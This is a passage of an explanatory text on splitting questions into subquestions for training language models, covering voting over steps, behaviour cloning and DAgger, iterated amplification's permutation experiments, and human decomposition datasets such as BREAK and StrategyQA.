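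Voting can carry a process much further than that. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes just over a million moves. Each call to a model produced a single move, and the system kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the right move has a probability p and competes with one wrong move, it wins with this probability:

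1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p at 0.99 and a lead of three votes, a million steps would all succeed about 36% of the time. A lead of four votes would raise that to 99% and take just over four calls per step. The system also discarded answers in the wrong format, on the theory that a model that gets the format wrong may have reasoned badly too. Discarding an answer resembles abstention, except that the system asked a model again instead of a person.

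The experiment shows that small steps and voting can keep a very long process free of errors, but the conditions were favourable. Meyerson and colleagues assumed that someone had already divided the task into steps, and they counted two answers as the same only if they matched exactly. Workers in a question tree have to divide the task themselves. If some of them begin with 300 × 5019 and others with 351 × 5000, their votes split between two good steps.

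### Voters who make the same mistake

The voting calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they are likely to be correlated. All the voters see the same context, so a badly worded subquestion can mislead every one of them. Three runs of the same worker model also share any errors learned from the training data. If one error in ten comes from a context that misleads every voter, the chance of getting through 195 steps with three voters falls from 94% to about 78%, and no number of extra voters could raise it above 82%.

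Using different models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared many pairs of models and found that when both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. More accurate models did so more often. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was worth only about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

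A majority vote can even do worse than the best model in it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but nothing in the votes showed which one. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

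*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) covers 67 models and shows that the share of questions on which every model fails limits how accurate any method of choosing among their answers can be. That share was close to zero on multiple-choice tests but not on open-ended mathematics and programming. Choosing the next subquestion is also open-ended, so this limit probably matters for question trees. These studies tested general-purpose models on whole questions, and very small steps may produce fewer shared errors. A developer would still have to measure how often the voters fail together, because their individual error rates don't show this.

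### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar contexts

We have so far assumed the same error rate throughout the tree. In practice, a model's mistake can put it in a context that never occurs in the training data. Suppose a worker model is asked how many litres one shower uses and replies "60 litres a minute". The workspace above now contains an answer that doesn't fit its question. A person would notice and ask how long a shower lasts. But if the recorded workers always gave a sensible answer here, the model has never seen anyone deal with a bad one, and it may go ahead and multiply using the 60.

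Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that a model's expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps. If the model errs with probability ε in the contexts an expert would reach, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps, because a mistake can come at any step and, in the worst case, every later step goes wrong too. Over 100 steps with an error rate of one in a thousand, a model that recovers at once makes 0.1 mistakes on average. If its first mistake makes every later step wrong, the average is about 5, and the bound is 10.

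The usual remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, begin with ordinary behaviour cloning. They then let the model act, ask the expert what to do in each situation it reaches, add those answers to the training data, and retrain it. After several rounds, the data includes the kinds of situations that the model's mistakes tend to lead to. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the model itself reaches. As long as the expert can recover quickly, the extra cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

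In one experiment, a program learned to steer a kart in a racing game from a person's driving. With behaviour cloning, recording more laps did not help, because the laps were much alike and never showed how to get back from the edge of the track. With DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In a Super Mario game, the player trained by behaviour cloning often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its records contained no example of getting unstuck.

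DAgger suits question trees fairly well because a worker needs only the context to choose an action. Developers can show a workspace that the model has made mistakes in to someone who knows nothing about the rest of the tree. Iterated amplification does something similar by continually retraining its human predictor. Each abstention also produces a label of this kind, since a person then acts in a context that was difficult for the model. But abstention alone never collects labels for contexts in which the model is confident and wrong, so people also have to check some of the steps that the model did not hand back. DAgger's drawback is that workers have to remain available after the first round of recording.

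Later theory makes behaviour cloning look better than the quadratic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed it with the logarithmic loss from the background section. Suppose that an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the model is capable of representing the expert's policy exactly. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the model's average total reward then falls short of the expert's by no more than this:

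8R × log(2N/δ) / n

R is the largest possible total reward, N the number of policies the model could have learned, and n the number of complete recorded runs. The number of steps does not appear in the bound. If only the final answer counts and R is 1, then with a million possible policies and 95% confidence, about 1,400 runs are needed to bring the bound down to 0.1, whether each run has ten steps or ten thousand. The ten-thousand-step runs contain a thousand times as many recorded steps, so the human work still grows with the length of the task.

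The proof compares whole runs instead of single steps. Until the model first departs from what the expert would do, it only sees situations the expert could also have reached, so the chance of any departure is the same whether one follows the model or the expert. A departure can worsen the result by at most R. The old bound remains correct for methods that learn a separate policy for each step, but a worker model uses the same policy at every step. Under these assumptions, no method that keeps consulting the expert, including DAgger, can do better in general.

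Ought's workers did not meet the first assumption, since different people choose different steps in the same context. For such experts the bound shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. If every step earns a reward, the quadratic growth can also return. The second assumption fails if workers use knowledge that the model lacks. It probably failed for the kart, whose controller could only compute a weighted sum of the pixels in a tiny image. Foster and his co-authors tested cloning on a simulated walker and an Atari game and found that it did no worse on longer tasks. Their results for text generation were less clear. They also think consulting the expert probably has practical benefits that current theory doesn't capture.

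### Why automating 90% of the steps is not enough

Even if a model never errs, a large tree still needs too much human work when the model handles only some of the steps. If every worker asks 100 subquestions, automating 90% of the steps allows only half a level more depth for the same amount of human work, and automating 99% allows one more level.

The remaining work would also be spread throughout the tree. If a model abstains independently in one workspace out of ten, the chance that a worker and 100 assistants can all be automated is 0.9¹⁰¹, or about 1 in 42,000. Nearly every branch of that size would have to wait for a person.

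Replacing whole branches greatly reduces the number of people needed, though Stuhlmüller added that models would have to learn to do it from an amount of data that does not grow exponentially. In the earlier tree with three levels of assistants, automating 90% of the individual steps left about 100,000 people. If a distilled model instead answered 90 of every 100 subquestions, people would split up only the other ten. Each level would then be ten times the size of the one above, rather than a hundred times, and the whole tree would need 1,111 people. If the model could answer 99 of every 100, the tree would need four people.

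The decision to abstain now applies to a whole branch. In 2019, William Saunders, who led Ought's machine learning work, and Owain Evans proposed a project on deciding when to rely on a fast distilled model and when to run the decomposition, which takes more computation. The distilled model would need to predict whether its own answer was good enough. Its confident mistakes would also be hard to find, because it leaves no steps to read.

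## The human predictor in iterated amplification

Iterated amplification trains a worker model and a distilled model at the same time, and each depends on the other. The worker model, which Christiano and colleagues call the "human predictor" or H', learns to imitate a human expert, H. The distilled model, X, takes a question and returns an answer in one pass. H' chooses subquestions, copies of X answer them, and H' combines the answers. X then trains on the resulting answers.

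### Four processes at once

Training consists of four processes that run in parallel:

1. The software draws a question Q and gives it to H. H asks a subquestion Q₁, and X answers it with A₁. After a fixed number k of subquestions, H gives a final answer A, and the software stores the transcript (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A).
2. H' learns from these transcripts to predict each subquestion and the final answer from what came before it.
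3. The software draws many more questions and has H' answer them with the help of X, as H did in process 1. It keeps only the question and the final answer, (Q, A).
4. X learns from these pairs to give the final answer directly.

The transcript is the trace of a single workspace, in which H takes k + 1 actions. H' learns to imitate only those actions. X supplies A₁ to Aₖ, so H' does not learn to predict them.

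H' exists so that H has to take part only in process 1. X needs a huge number of examples, but H' needs far fewer because it only has to learn how to ask subquestions and combine the answers, not how to solve the whole task. Stuhlmüller similarly wrote in the comment on Ought's talk that experts who split up questions are in effect specifying algorithms, which software can apply to very large datasets to produce training examples.

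X improves in stages. At first it answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, X learns to answer these too, and so on. If all goes well, X's answers end up close to those an exponentially large team of copies of H would produce.

Nobody ever assembles that team, because each training example for X comes from a single level of splitting, and the software discards even that level once it has the final answer. H' still exists after training, so a developer could use it to break a question down level by level and read the resulting tree. That tree would show how H' approaches the question, but X may have reached its answer very differently.

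### Applying a permutation thirteen times

One of the paper's test problems shows what each model learns. A permutation σ sends every number in a set to a number in the same set, and no two numbers go to the same place. The following one, invented for illustration, has eight numbers, the size at which training began:

1→6, 2→5, 3→8, 4→1, 5→7, 6→3, 7→4, 8→2

H has to find σ¹³(1), the result of applying σ to 1 thirteen times. H halves the exponent, rounding down, and asks for that power of σ twice, the second time on the first answer. If the exponent was odd, H then applies σ once more. Here H asks for σ⁶(1) and gets 7, asks for σ⁶(7) and gets 2, then asks for σ(2) and gets 5, which is H's answer.

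The last of these subquestions asks about a single application of σ. When H asks a question like this, the software looks up the true answer instead of passing the question to X. Christiano and colleagues call such questions primitive, and facts about the permutation enter the training examples only through them.

| Model | What it sees | What it learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| H' | What is σ¹³(1)? | Ask: What is σ⁶(1)? |
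| H' | The same, with the answer 7 | Ask: What is σ⁶(7)? |
| H' | The same, with the answers 7 and 2 | Ask: What is σ(2)? |
| H' | The same, with the answers 7, 2 and 5 | Reply: 5 |
| X | The whole permutation, and the question: What is σ¹³(1)? | 5 |

H' never receives the whole permutation and doesn't need it, because the halving rule is the same for every permutation. X has a harder task, because it must learn to apply any permutation thirteen times in one pass, though it doesn't have to do so by halving. Memorising that σ¹³(1) is 5 doesn't help, since X gets a new random permutation each time.

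A full tree for σ¹³(1) would contain seven questions to split up and thirteen lookups. Training avoids building it because X answers the two questions about σ⁶ directly. This works only if X is already good at them. If X gets σ⁶ right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, the target for σ¹³ is right about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy drop slightly from one level to the next. Squares and cubes need only lookups, so H' soon got almost all of them right. X learned these next, which made powers from 4 to 7 possible, and the process continued up to powers between 32 and 63.

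The designers also have to make sure X gets enough practice on the subquestions. For this task, they first picked one of the ranges 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 at random, and then a random exponent within it. The 13th power therefore came up one time in 40, the 6th one time in 20 and the 3rd one time in 10. If they had drawn exponents uniformly from 2 to 63, squares and cubes would have made up only about 3% of the questions, although every higher power depends on them.

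### Why H' has to keep learning

Training H' first and X afterwards would be simpler, but the contexts H' must handle include X's answers, which change as X improves. In the permutation task this hardly matters, since H passes on whatever number X returns.

It matters more in another task, finding the shortest path between two points in a network. To choose the first step from x towards y, H asks X for a suggestion. H then gets a second one, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and checks whether each suggestion is a neighbour of x. If neither is, H replies with a random neighbour. If only one is, H replies with that one. If both are, H asks for their distances to y and replies with the closer one.

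Early in training, X's suggestions will rarely pass the check, so the transcripts will contain few cases where H had to choose between two usable suggestions. An H' trained only on those transcripts would have little basis for imitating H once X improved. H therefore keeps producing transcripts with the current version of X throughout training. DAgger relies on the same idea, but it deals with unfamiliar situations caused by the model's own mistakes rather than by another model's improvement.

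Two details help keep this loop stable. H' consults an average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one, which seemed to make training steadier in early experiments. H can also reply "?" when X's answers are inconsistent or inconclusive, for example when the suggested first step is not next to x, and X learns to abstain in the same way. Christiano and colleagues excluded the "?" answers when deciding whether X was ready for larger problems, because a model can predict them without having learned the task.

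### Five tasks, and how X did on them

In each of the paper's five tasks, X gets a large set of facts and answers questions about them. The size of the set grows from 8 to 64 during training.

| Task | Question | How H splits it up |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of σ? | Ask for half the exponent, twice |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given a list of definitions such as x = f(y, z)? | Look up the definition, ask for y and z, then look up f |
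| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*? | Replace the first star with 0, then with 1, and add the results |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label |

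Christiano and colleagues compared X with a model that learned from true answers. X solved all five tasks and needed at most a modest number of extra training steps. It used about twice as much computation per question, because H' and X had to run between 3 and 10 times to produce a target. The comparison model needed tens of millions of true answers, whereas X needed only thousands or tens of thousands of decisions from H about how to split a question.

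Amplification was unlikely to win this comparison, and Christiano and colleagues didn't expect it to. It is meant for tasks where no true answers are available to learn from. Coming close is still informative, because X trained almost entirely on targets it had helped to produce. Its early mistakes could have compounded, but they didn't on these tasks.

The original code came with a warning not to expect it to run. William Saunders and a developer who goes by rmoehn got it working again in *rmoehn/amplification*. A tiny model reached close to 100% accuracy on small permutation problems after about 4,000 training steps, or around 25 minutes on an ordinary processor. This confirms the basic result only on the easiest task.

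The developer also deliberately made the overseer (H' together with its copies of X) fail some of the time, and found that X could become more reliable than the overseer it was learning from. This is plausible if the failures are random, because the wrong answers then have no pattern to learn and the right answer remains the best guess. If a worker makes the same mistake every time, however, X can learn that mistake.

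### H was a program

In each of these experiments, H was a short program that Christiano and colleagues wrote for the task, not a person, so H' did not imitate any human traces. The program always follows the same procedure and makes no reading errors. To copy it, H' has to learn, for example, to halve a number and ask the same kind of question twice. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up interesting questions, or whether a model could learn the messy way in which they would do it.

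The experiments did test the other half of the scheme, in which X learns from answers that H' assembles with X's help. That half could easily have failed. But evidence that a model can take over a human worker's job has to come from elsewhere.

The paper lists further simplifications. A computer can work out the true answers to all five tasks, which made progress easy to measure, but the intended uses have no such answers. X copied final answers, though Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward instead. They also knew what kinds of subquestions their programs would ask, and chose a distribution of questions that covered them all. With a question about a transit system, nobody knows in advance what workers will ask, so the designers would have to keep extending the distribution.

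### One model instead of two

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describe a version in which a single model M serves as both H' and X. They sort tasks into levels of difficulty, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. People provide solutions to the easiest tasks, T₀, as the base case of the recursion. For the recursive step, they demonstrate how to turn a harder task into tasks one level down and combine the results.

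M first learns both by supervised learning. It can then solve a task in T₁ by splitting it into tasks in T₀. It trains on its own solutions until it can solve T₁ tasks directly, uses that ability to split up tasks in T₂, and continues upwards.

Their example is teaching multiplication to a model, M, that can already add. The base case is products of single digits and multiplication by 10. The demonstrations show how to break up larger products, for instance 8 × 17 into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7. At first, 384 × 19 would need many calls to M, because it has to be split into 300 × 19 and 84 × 19, and so on down to single digits. After enough rounds, M should give the answer in one call.

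Evans and colleagues explain why this may not work. A small, simple neural network cannot learn to multiply large numbers in a single call even from true answers, and learning from its own answers will generally be harder. For any model M, the tree of calls to M can also grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and an exponential tree cannot generally be compressed into one call.

Whether a tree can be compressed depends on whether there is a shortcut. For permutations, one can compute σ² for all the numbers at once instead of following a single number through the tree, then compute σ⁴ from σ² and σ⁸ from σ⁴, and combine σ⁸, σ⁴ and σ to get σ¹³. Each round doubles the power, so even σ⁶³ takes only a handful of rounds, and a network with several layers could learn something similar. Addition is another favourable case. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) describes a small language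 model that could add only by writing out its working. After the model was trained on the answers it reached this way, its accuracy without working rose from 0% to 94.7%.

Many interesting problems probably have no exact shortcut, but an approximation can still be useful. Evans and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by searching through possible moves and training a network to predict the results. The network doesn't play perfectly, but it plays very well by human standards, and even better when combined with search.

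The single-model version has the advantage that M can still split up questions after training, so it can fall back on a full tree when a direct answer isn't good enough. Christiano's team trained a new model for each of the five tasks, and each model only turned a problem into smaller problems of the same kind. Evans and colleagues wanted one model to learn many kinds of splitting, starting with school mathematics. They expected that people's usual way of solving such problems would not give the most useful decompositions, and that experts would have to learn a better way before anyone recorded them. They were not working on the projects themselves, and as of mid-2019 they knew of no published research that applied the method to tasks in natural language.

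### Why decompose if the tree is thrown away?

The reader who objected to Stuhlmüller's comment thought the approach was circular. People write down their reasoning in small steps because it is hard to teach a model sound reasoning from questions and answers alone. But the resulting trees are too big to run, so developers train a model on questions and answers anyway. The reader understood why people would divide a task that is too difficult for one person, but not why they would divide questions that people can answer.

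The usual reply is that the tree supplies answers nobody could give directly. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of this so far. Models created their own training answers either by answering a hard problem directly or by answering its parts and combining those answers, using a fixed rule or the model itself. In both cases, the models were then trained to solve the whole problem in one pass.

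One task was to write a chain of text-processing commands, such as one that outputs the first five lines of a file and then sorts them. The model already knew 119 commands. In the first round, 91% of the answers it built by combining single commands were correct, compared with 8% of the answers it wrote directly. After three rounds of training, the model that had learned from combined answers wrote between 83% and 94% of chains correctly, depending on their length. These included chains of five and six commands, although it had trained on chains of at most four. The model that had learned from its own direct answers never got above 11%.

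The advantage was smaller where the model could already answer many of the questions. Another task used questions such as "When did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?", which require first identifying the person. For the largest model, 65% of the combined answers were correct in the first round, compared with 53% of the direct answers.

Shin and colleagues give a simple condition for when splitting produces better training answers. Suppose that at least one part gets a wrong answer with probability ε, and that the rule for combining the parts gives a wrong result with probability ξ even when all the parts are right. Combined answers are then sure to be more accurate than direct ones if

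ε + ξ < direct error rate

If a question has three parts, each of which is answered wrong 5% of the time, and the rule for combining the answers is sound, at most 15% of the combined answers are wrong. That is a large improvement for a question people get wrong half the time. But if a few experts working together would get it wrong only 5% of the time, decomposing the question could easily make the training data worse, as well as more expensive.

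Another reason to make the pieces tiny is that, according to Stuhlmüller's talk, short questions and answers make workers easier to automate and, in the long run, reduce a certain class of security vulnerabilities. Small steps therefore help H', even though X never sees them. They may also be necessary for questions far beyond the people involved. Stuhlmüller admits in his comment that the talk's examples, which split up fairly concrete questions, involved "a bit of a sleight of hand". To go far beyond what people know, workers would have to spell out general methods for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which seems harder to get right.

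### When the parts are right and the whole is wrong

The weak point of the usual reply is ξ, the error in the rule for combining the parts. Shin and colleagues show how large this error can be with a deliberately crude method for adding long numbers. The method cuts the numbers into blocks, adds each pair of blocks and writes the results side by side. This gives the right answer for 1133 + 2244. For 1160 + 2245, it adds 11 and 22 to get 33, adds 60 and 45 to get 105, and returns 33105 instead of 3405. Both partial sums are correct, but the rule cannot carry the 1.

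A model trained on all the answers from this rule got only 33.5% of sums with 8 to 23 digits right. When the experimenters removed every example with a carry between blocks, accuracy rose to 93.7%. The model could then solve many sums that needed such a carry, probably because it had learned to carry within blocks. The experimenters knew which examples to remove because they knew how addition works. For a question that no one can answer directly, it may not be obvious where the splitting goes wrong.

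Removing bad examples can also leave gaps. In a task about finding the longest run of a repeated symbol, the rule took the longest run from each half of a string and kept the longer of the two, so it could never produce a longer run that crossed the middle. The trained model was accurate overall but failed on almost every string in which the crossing run was at least three symbols longer than any run in either half. A question tree could similarly miss any conclusion that appears only when someone looks at two branches together.

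Errors in the parts also limit progress. When the task was to find a route through connected rooms, a model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% reached 19.4%.

Shin and colleagues also measured how much discarding the decomposition tree reduces accuracy. They gave the untrained model the correct way to split each test problem and compared its results with those of the trained model, which had to answer in one pass. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

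| Task | Untrained, direct | Untrained, with the splitting supplied | Trained, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of 2–6 commands | 5.2 | 94.9 | 88.1 |
| Routes through 2–13 rooms | 0.0 | 88.6 | 80.9 |
| Sums with 8–23 digits | 0.0 | 23.2 | 93.7 |
| Two-step questions, largest model | 43.1 | 63.4 | 59.2 |
| Four-step questions, largest model | 38.3 | 43.9 | 51.5 |

Keeping the tree was usually somewhat more accurate when the rule for combining answers was sound. The trained model was more accurate on four-step questions, where the untrained model had to get every step right, and on sums, where the trained model had learned to do better than the faulty rule. Discarding the tree therefore caused only a modest loss of accuracy in these tests. Trained models also answer in one call and do not need instructions for splitting a problem.

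Experiments of this kind cannot use questions that are beyond people, because the experimenters need to know the right answers. Shin and colleagues instead used small models that could not solve the full problems, much as Christiano's team used a program that could manage only squares and cubes without help. Shin's team also specified in advance how to split the problems, so their method has no equivalent of H'. Their work supports the case for training X on combined answers, but it does not show whether a model can learn from people how to split a question.

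### Versions in ordinary language

No published system seems to carry out the whole 2018 scheme in ordinary language with human experts, but several projects have built parts of it. The largest is an OpenAI project on summarising novels, which Christiano helped manage. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) describes the project as a form of iterated amplification.

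The software cut each book into passages, a version of GPT-3 summarised them, and the same model summarised the summaries until only one was left. People wrote some of the summaries for the model to copy and compared pairs of the model's own attempts. They saw only the text that the model had to summarise, along with summaries of earlier parts, so they worked under much the same restrictions as Ought's workers. Having them read the whole book would have made each training example more than 50 times as expensive. A person can summarise a novel without splitting it up, so the tree's main benefit here was its lower cost.

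On 40 popular books from 2020, readers gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries a 6 out of 7, a score that some human summaries also received. The model's average score was well below the human average, and its summaries of whole books scored lower than those of any single step because errors accumulated from step to step. Some of these errors occurred because the model could see only part of the text at each step. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model, which could not see the rest of the chapter, described this as a marriage proposal.

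Wu and colleagues also encountered the problem that requires H' to keep learning. Each new version of the model produced different summaries, so the higher-level steps received text unlike anything in their training data. More training on the lowest level generally improved the level above.

The project left out two important parts of the original scheme. A fixed program did all the splitting, so the model never learned to ask a subquestion. The project also had no X, because Wu and colleagues did not train a model to go straight from a book to its summary. Their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, and most of the computation went into the lowest level, so training such a model would have saved little computation. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), which describes a way for people to improve question trees run by language models, still lists distillation as future work, as a way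 to make large trees more efficient to use.

Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), in *LADDER*, had a small language model generate easier versions of difficult integrals and train on them, which raised its accuracy on undergraduate problems from 1% to 82%. Like iterated amplification, LADDER works up from easy problems to hard ones, but it uses the easier integrals only for practice and doesn't combine their answers into a solution to the hard one.

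A closer match for H' comes from *Distilling LLMs' Decomposition Abilities into Compact Language Models* (2024), in which three small models learned by behaviour cloning to ask the subquestions that ChatGPT would ask. When ChatGPT answered their subquestions, the final answers were right 50.7% of the time on average, compared with 68.2% when ChatGPT also asked the subquestions. When a weaker model, LLaMA 7B, answered instead, the figures fell to 14.5% and 23.4%. Changing the answering model made a much bigger difference than changing the asking model, so even a good H' can achieve little while X is weak. Here too, the worker that the small models copied was not a person.

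## Language models trained on human decompositions

In an earlier attempt, in 2019, Ought fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to split questions, using examples supplied by people. Fine-tuning gives an existing model further training on a smaller set of examples. GPT-2 had already learned to predict text from the web, so it had a command of English and some general knowledge. Ought still relied on people for nearly all its experiments, because it thought machine learning was not yet advanced enough for open-ended reasoning. It ran the GPT-2 projects to keep its work with people close to what models would later need, and to get a better idea of when models could do the work instead.

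### GPT-2 and the cells in a frog

One project used Complex Web Questions, a public dataset of questions such as "Where is the end of the river that originates in Shannon Pot?" GPT-2 broke each question into subquestions. For this example, they would be "Which river originates in Shannon Pot?" and "Where does that river end?" The system then searched Google for an answer to each subquestion and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the original questions correctly.

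For the other project, Ought began collecting its own numerical estimation questions, such as how much all the world's beards weigh and how long people would have breathable air if plants stopped producing oxygen. GPT-2 learned from human demonstrations how to split such questions, but only when the demonstrations followed a strict format. The table shows the entry for a question about one of the world's smallest frogs.

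| Field | Purpose | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The question in ordinary English | How many cells are in an adult Paedophryne amauensis frog? |
| Formalization | The quantity to estimate, in a fixed style | number cells in an adult Paedophryne amauensis frog |
| A1 | The first subquestion | volume adult Paedophryne amauensis frog |
| A2 | The second subquestion | volume cell in adult Paedophryne amauensis frog |
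| Aggregation | How to combine the answers | A1 / A2 |

Ought settled on this format partly by estimating how quickly the model would improve with more data of different kinds.

The entry is a plan, so it is simpler than the traces Ought had in mind. In the earlier example about showers, the worker asked the second subquestion after seeing the answer to the first. Here, someone writes both subquestions and the final division before anyone answers either one. A model can learn from such entries how to begin, but not what to do when an answer is missing or absurd.

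On questions set aside for validation, GPT-2's predictions matched the human steps 15% of the time. Ought called the results of the two projects "initial (weak) evidence" that fine-tuning language models on decompositions might be promising.

### Several good ways to count cells

Dividing one volume by another is not the only way to estimate the number of cells in a frog. Someone could also divide the frog's weight by the weight of a cell, or take a published figure for a larger animal and scale it down. Suppose that 50% of workers would use volumes, 30% weights and 20% the larger animal. A model that reproduced these proportions perfectly, as behaviour cloning is meant to do, would choose the same approach as the recorded worker with this probability:

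0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

It would match even less often if the wording also had to agree. The 85% of GPT-2's predictions that did not match may therefore include many good steps, and the score does not measure how many.

The score also treats every mismatch alike, so asking for the frog's weight and asking for its colour both count as failures. Ought saw this as a general problem with learning from demonstrations. A model that can't copy a person exactly needs some measure of how far its step is from the recorded one, and the recording doesn't provide one. This was one of Ought's reasons for switching to factored evaluation, its name for splitting up the work of judging answers.

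### BREAK: crowdworkers split 84,000 questions

The BREAK collection, from *Break It Down* (Wolfson, Geva and colleagues, 2020), shows how large the gap between matching and being right can be. It contains 83,978 decompositions by 64 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. At $0.40 each, the decompositions cost about $34,000, enough for 1,700 steps of a story at the rate MIRI first paid. To qualify, workers had to split at least eight of ten test questions correctly. Experts kept checking their work and judged 97.4% of a sample of 500 decompositions correct.

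The questions came from ten existing collections, including Complex Web Questions, and were about databases, pictures or texts. Workers saw only the question. Each step had to perform one of 13 operations, such as selecting, filtering or counting things, and could refer to earlier steps by number. The result was a plan, like the frog entry. For example, "How many objects other than cylinders are there?" became four steps: objects; cylinders; #1 besides #2; the number of #3.

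Wolfson and colleagues trained several models to produce these plans. The best was a neural network that could copy words from the question. Its output was identical to the worker's for 15.7% of the test questions. For "high-level" decompositions, which merge several operations into one step, the figure was 8.3%. The team then read 100 of the network's predictions, 50 of each kind.

| Prediction | Standard decompositions | High-level decompositions |
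|---|---|---|
| Identical to the worker's | 24% | 8% |
| Different but equivalent | 30% | 46% |
| Wrong | 46% | 46% |

The network was right 54% of the time on both kinds, but an exact comparison would have rejected most of its correct answers. For the question about cylinders, it counted all the objects, counted the cylinders, and subtracted. People also split the same request in different ways. For a request for Thursday flights from Atlanta to Baltimore, one person might start with all flights and narrow them down in four more steps, while another might start with flights from Atlanta to Baltimore and need two more.

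Wolfson and colleagues also measured the distance between two decompositions by drawing each as a graph, with steps as points and references as arrows, and counting the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. One version allowed for merged and split steps, but it took so much computation that they used it only on graphs of up to five steps. Unlike an exact comparison, this kind of measure gives partial credit. It still doesn't reliably separate harmless changes from serious ones, since replacing "highest" with "lowest" changes one word but reverses the meaning.

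### Better searches, but not always better answers

To see whether decompositions improved final answers, the team tested systems on 2,765 questions from HotpotQA, where each question requires two Wikipedia paragraphs. One system searched with the whole question. Another searched for and answered each step in turn. A third used the steps only to search, then gave the paragraphs it found and the original question to a model that answered in one go. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one.

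| Method | Source of the steps | Found both paragraphs | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole question | None | 46.3% | 43.3 |
| Step by step | Workers | 59.2% | 44.6 |
| Step by step | Trained model | 52.5% | 37.7 |
| Steps for searching only | Workers | 59.2% | 52.4 |
| Steps for searching only | Trained model | 52.5% | 49.3 |

When the system used the steps to search, the trained model's steps gave about two thirds of the gain that human steps did. Answering step by step was much less successful, and with the model's steps it did worse than not splitting the question. The comparison is a little unfair to answering step by step, because the software could not carry out some operations, such as yes-or-no steps, and its reading model had not been trained on HotpotQA. But it suggests that the decompositions helped mainly by showing the system what to look for.

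In *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2022) gave models the relevant text along with the question and tested several ways of adding BREAK's human decompositions. When models were trained on all the data, none of these methods did better than training on plain questions and answers. Models that had not been fine-tuned did benefit from the steps, but fine-tuning on plain questions and answers worked better after somewhere between 100 and 500 examples, depending on the model. Of the 50 errors Wei and colleagues examined in step-by-step answers, 40% came from a mistake in an earlier step and 42% were problems with the answer key.

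A few hundred correct answers were therefore more useful than the decompositions, which supports the objection from Stuhlmüller's reader, at least for questions people can already answer.

### StrategyQA: when the steps are not in the question

BREAK's workers could use only words from the question, a short list of common words, and references to earlier steps. The frog decomposition would violate this rule because it uses the word "volume", which does not appear in the question. Splitting up a question about frogs or transit systems requires an idea that workers can't get by rearranging the question's words.

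*Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) introduced StrategyQA, a collection of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that do require an idea to split into steps. To answer the question in the title, someone has to think of comparing the years of Aristotle's life with the year the laptop was invented. Separate groups of crowdworkers wrote the questions, split them into steps, and found Wikipedia paragraphs to support each step. Nineteen people wrote the decompositions. A complete example cost $4, ten times as much as a decomposition in BREAK, though the price also covered the question and the evidence.

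The workers who split the questions knew the answers and had a list of facts from whoever wrote each question. Experts who checked 100 decompositions found no logical flaws, but thought that 11% might depend on knowing the answer in advance. A model trained on such decompositions might learn to take steps that make sense only in hindsight. A worker in one of Ought's trees would not have known the answer in advance.

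Geva and colleagues also had two workers each decompose the same 50 questions. The workers followed the same line of reasoning on 44 of them, so having several good decompositions seems less of a problem than the frog example suggests. But the list of facts was meant to guide workers towards the question writer's approach, and they would probably have agreed less often without it.

The team then trained BART, a small language model, on the decompositions. Its steps were grammatical and well organised, but it often applied a strategy to the wrong question. When asked whether a lifeboat could rescue people in the Hooke Sea, it proposed finding the depth of the sea and how deep a lifeboat can dive, then comparing the two. It had learned that questions about vehicles and seas may call for comparing depths, but it did not account for the fact that lifeboats float. Such mistakes make a worker model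 harder to supervise than nonsense would, because each subquestion looks reasonable on its own.

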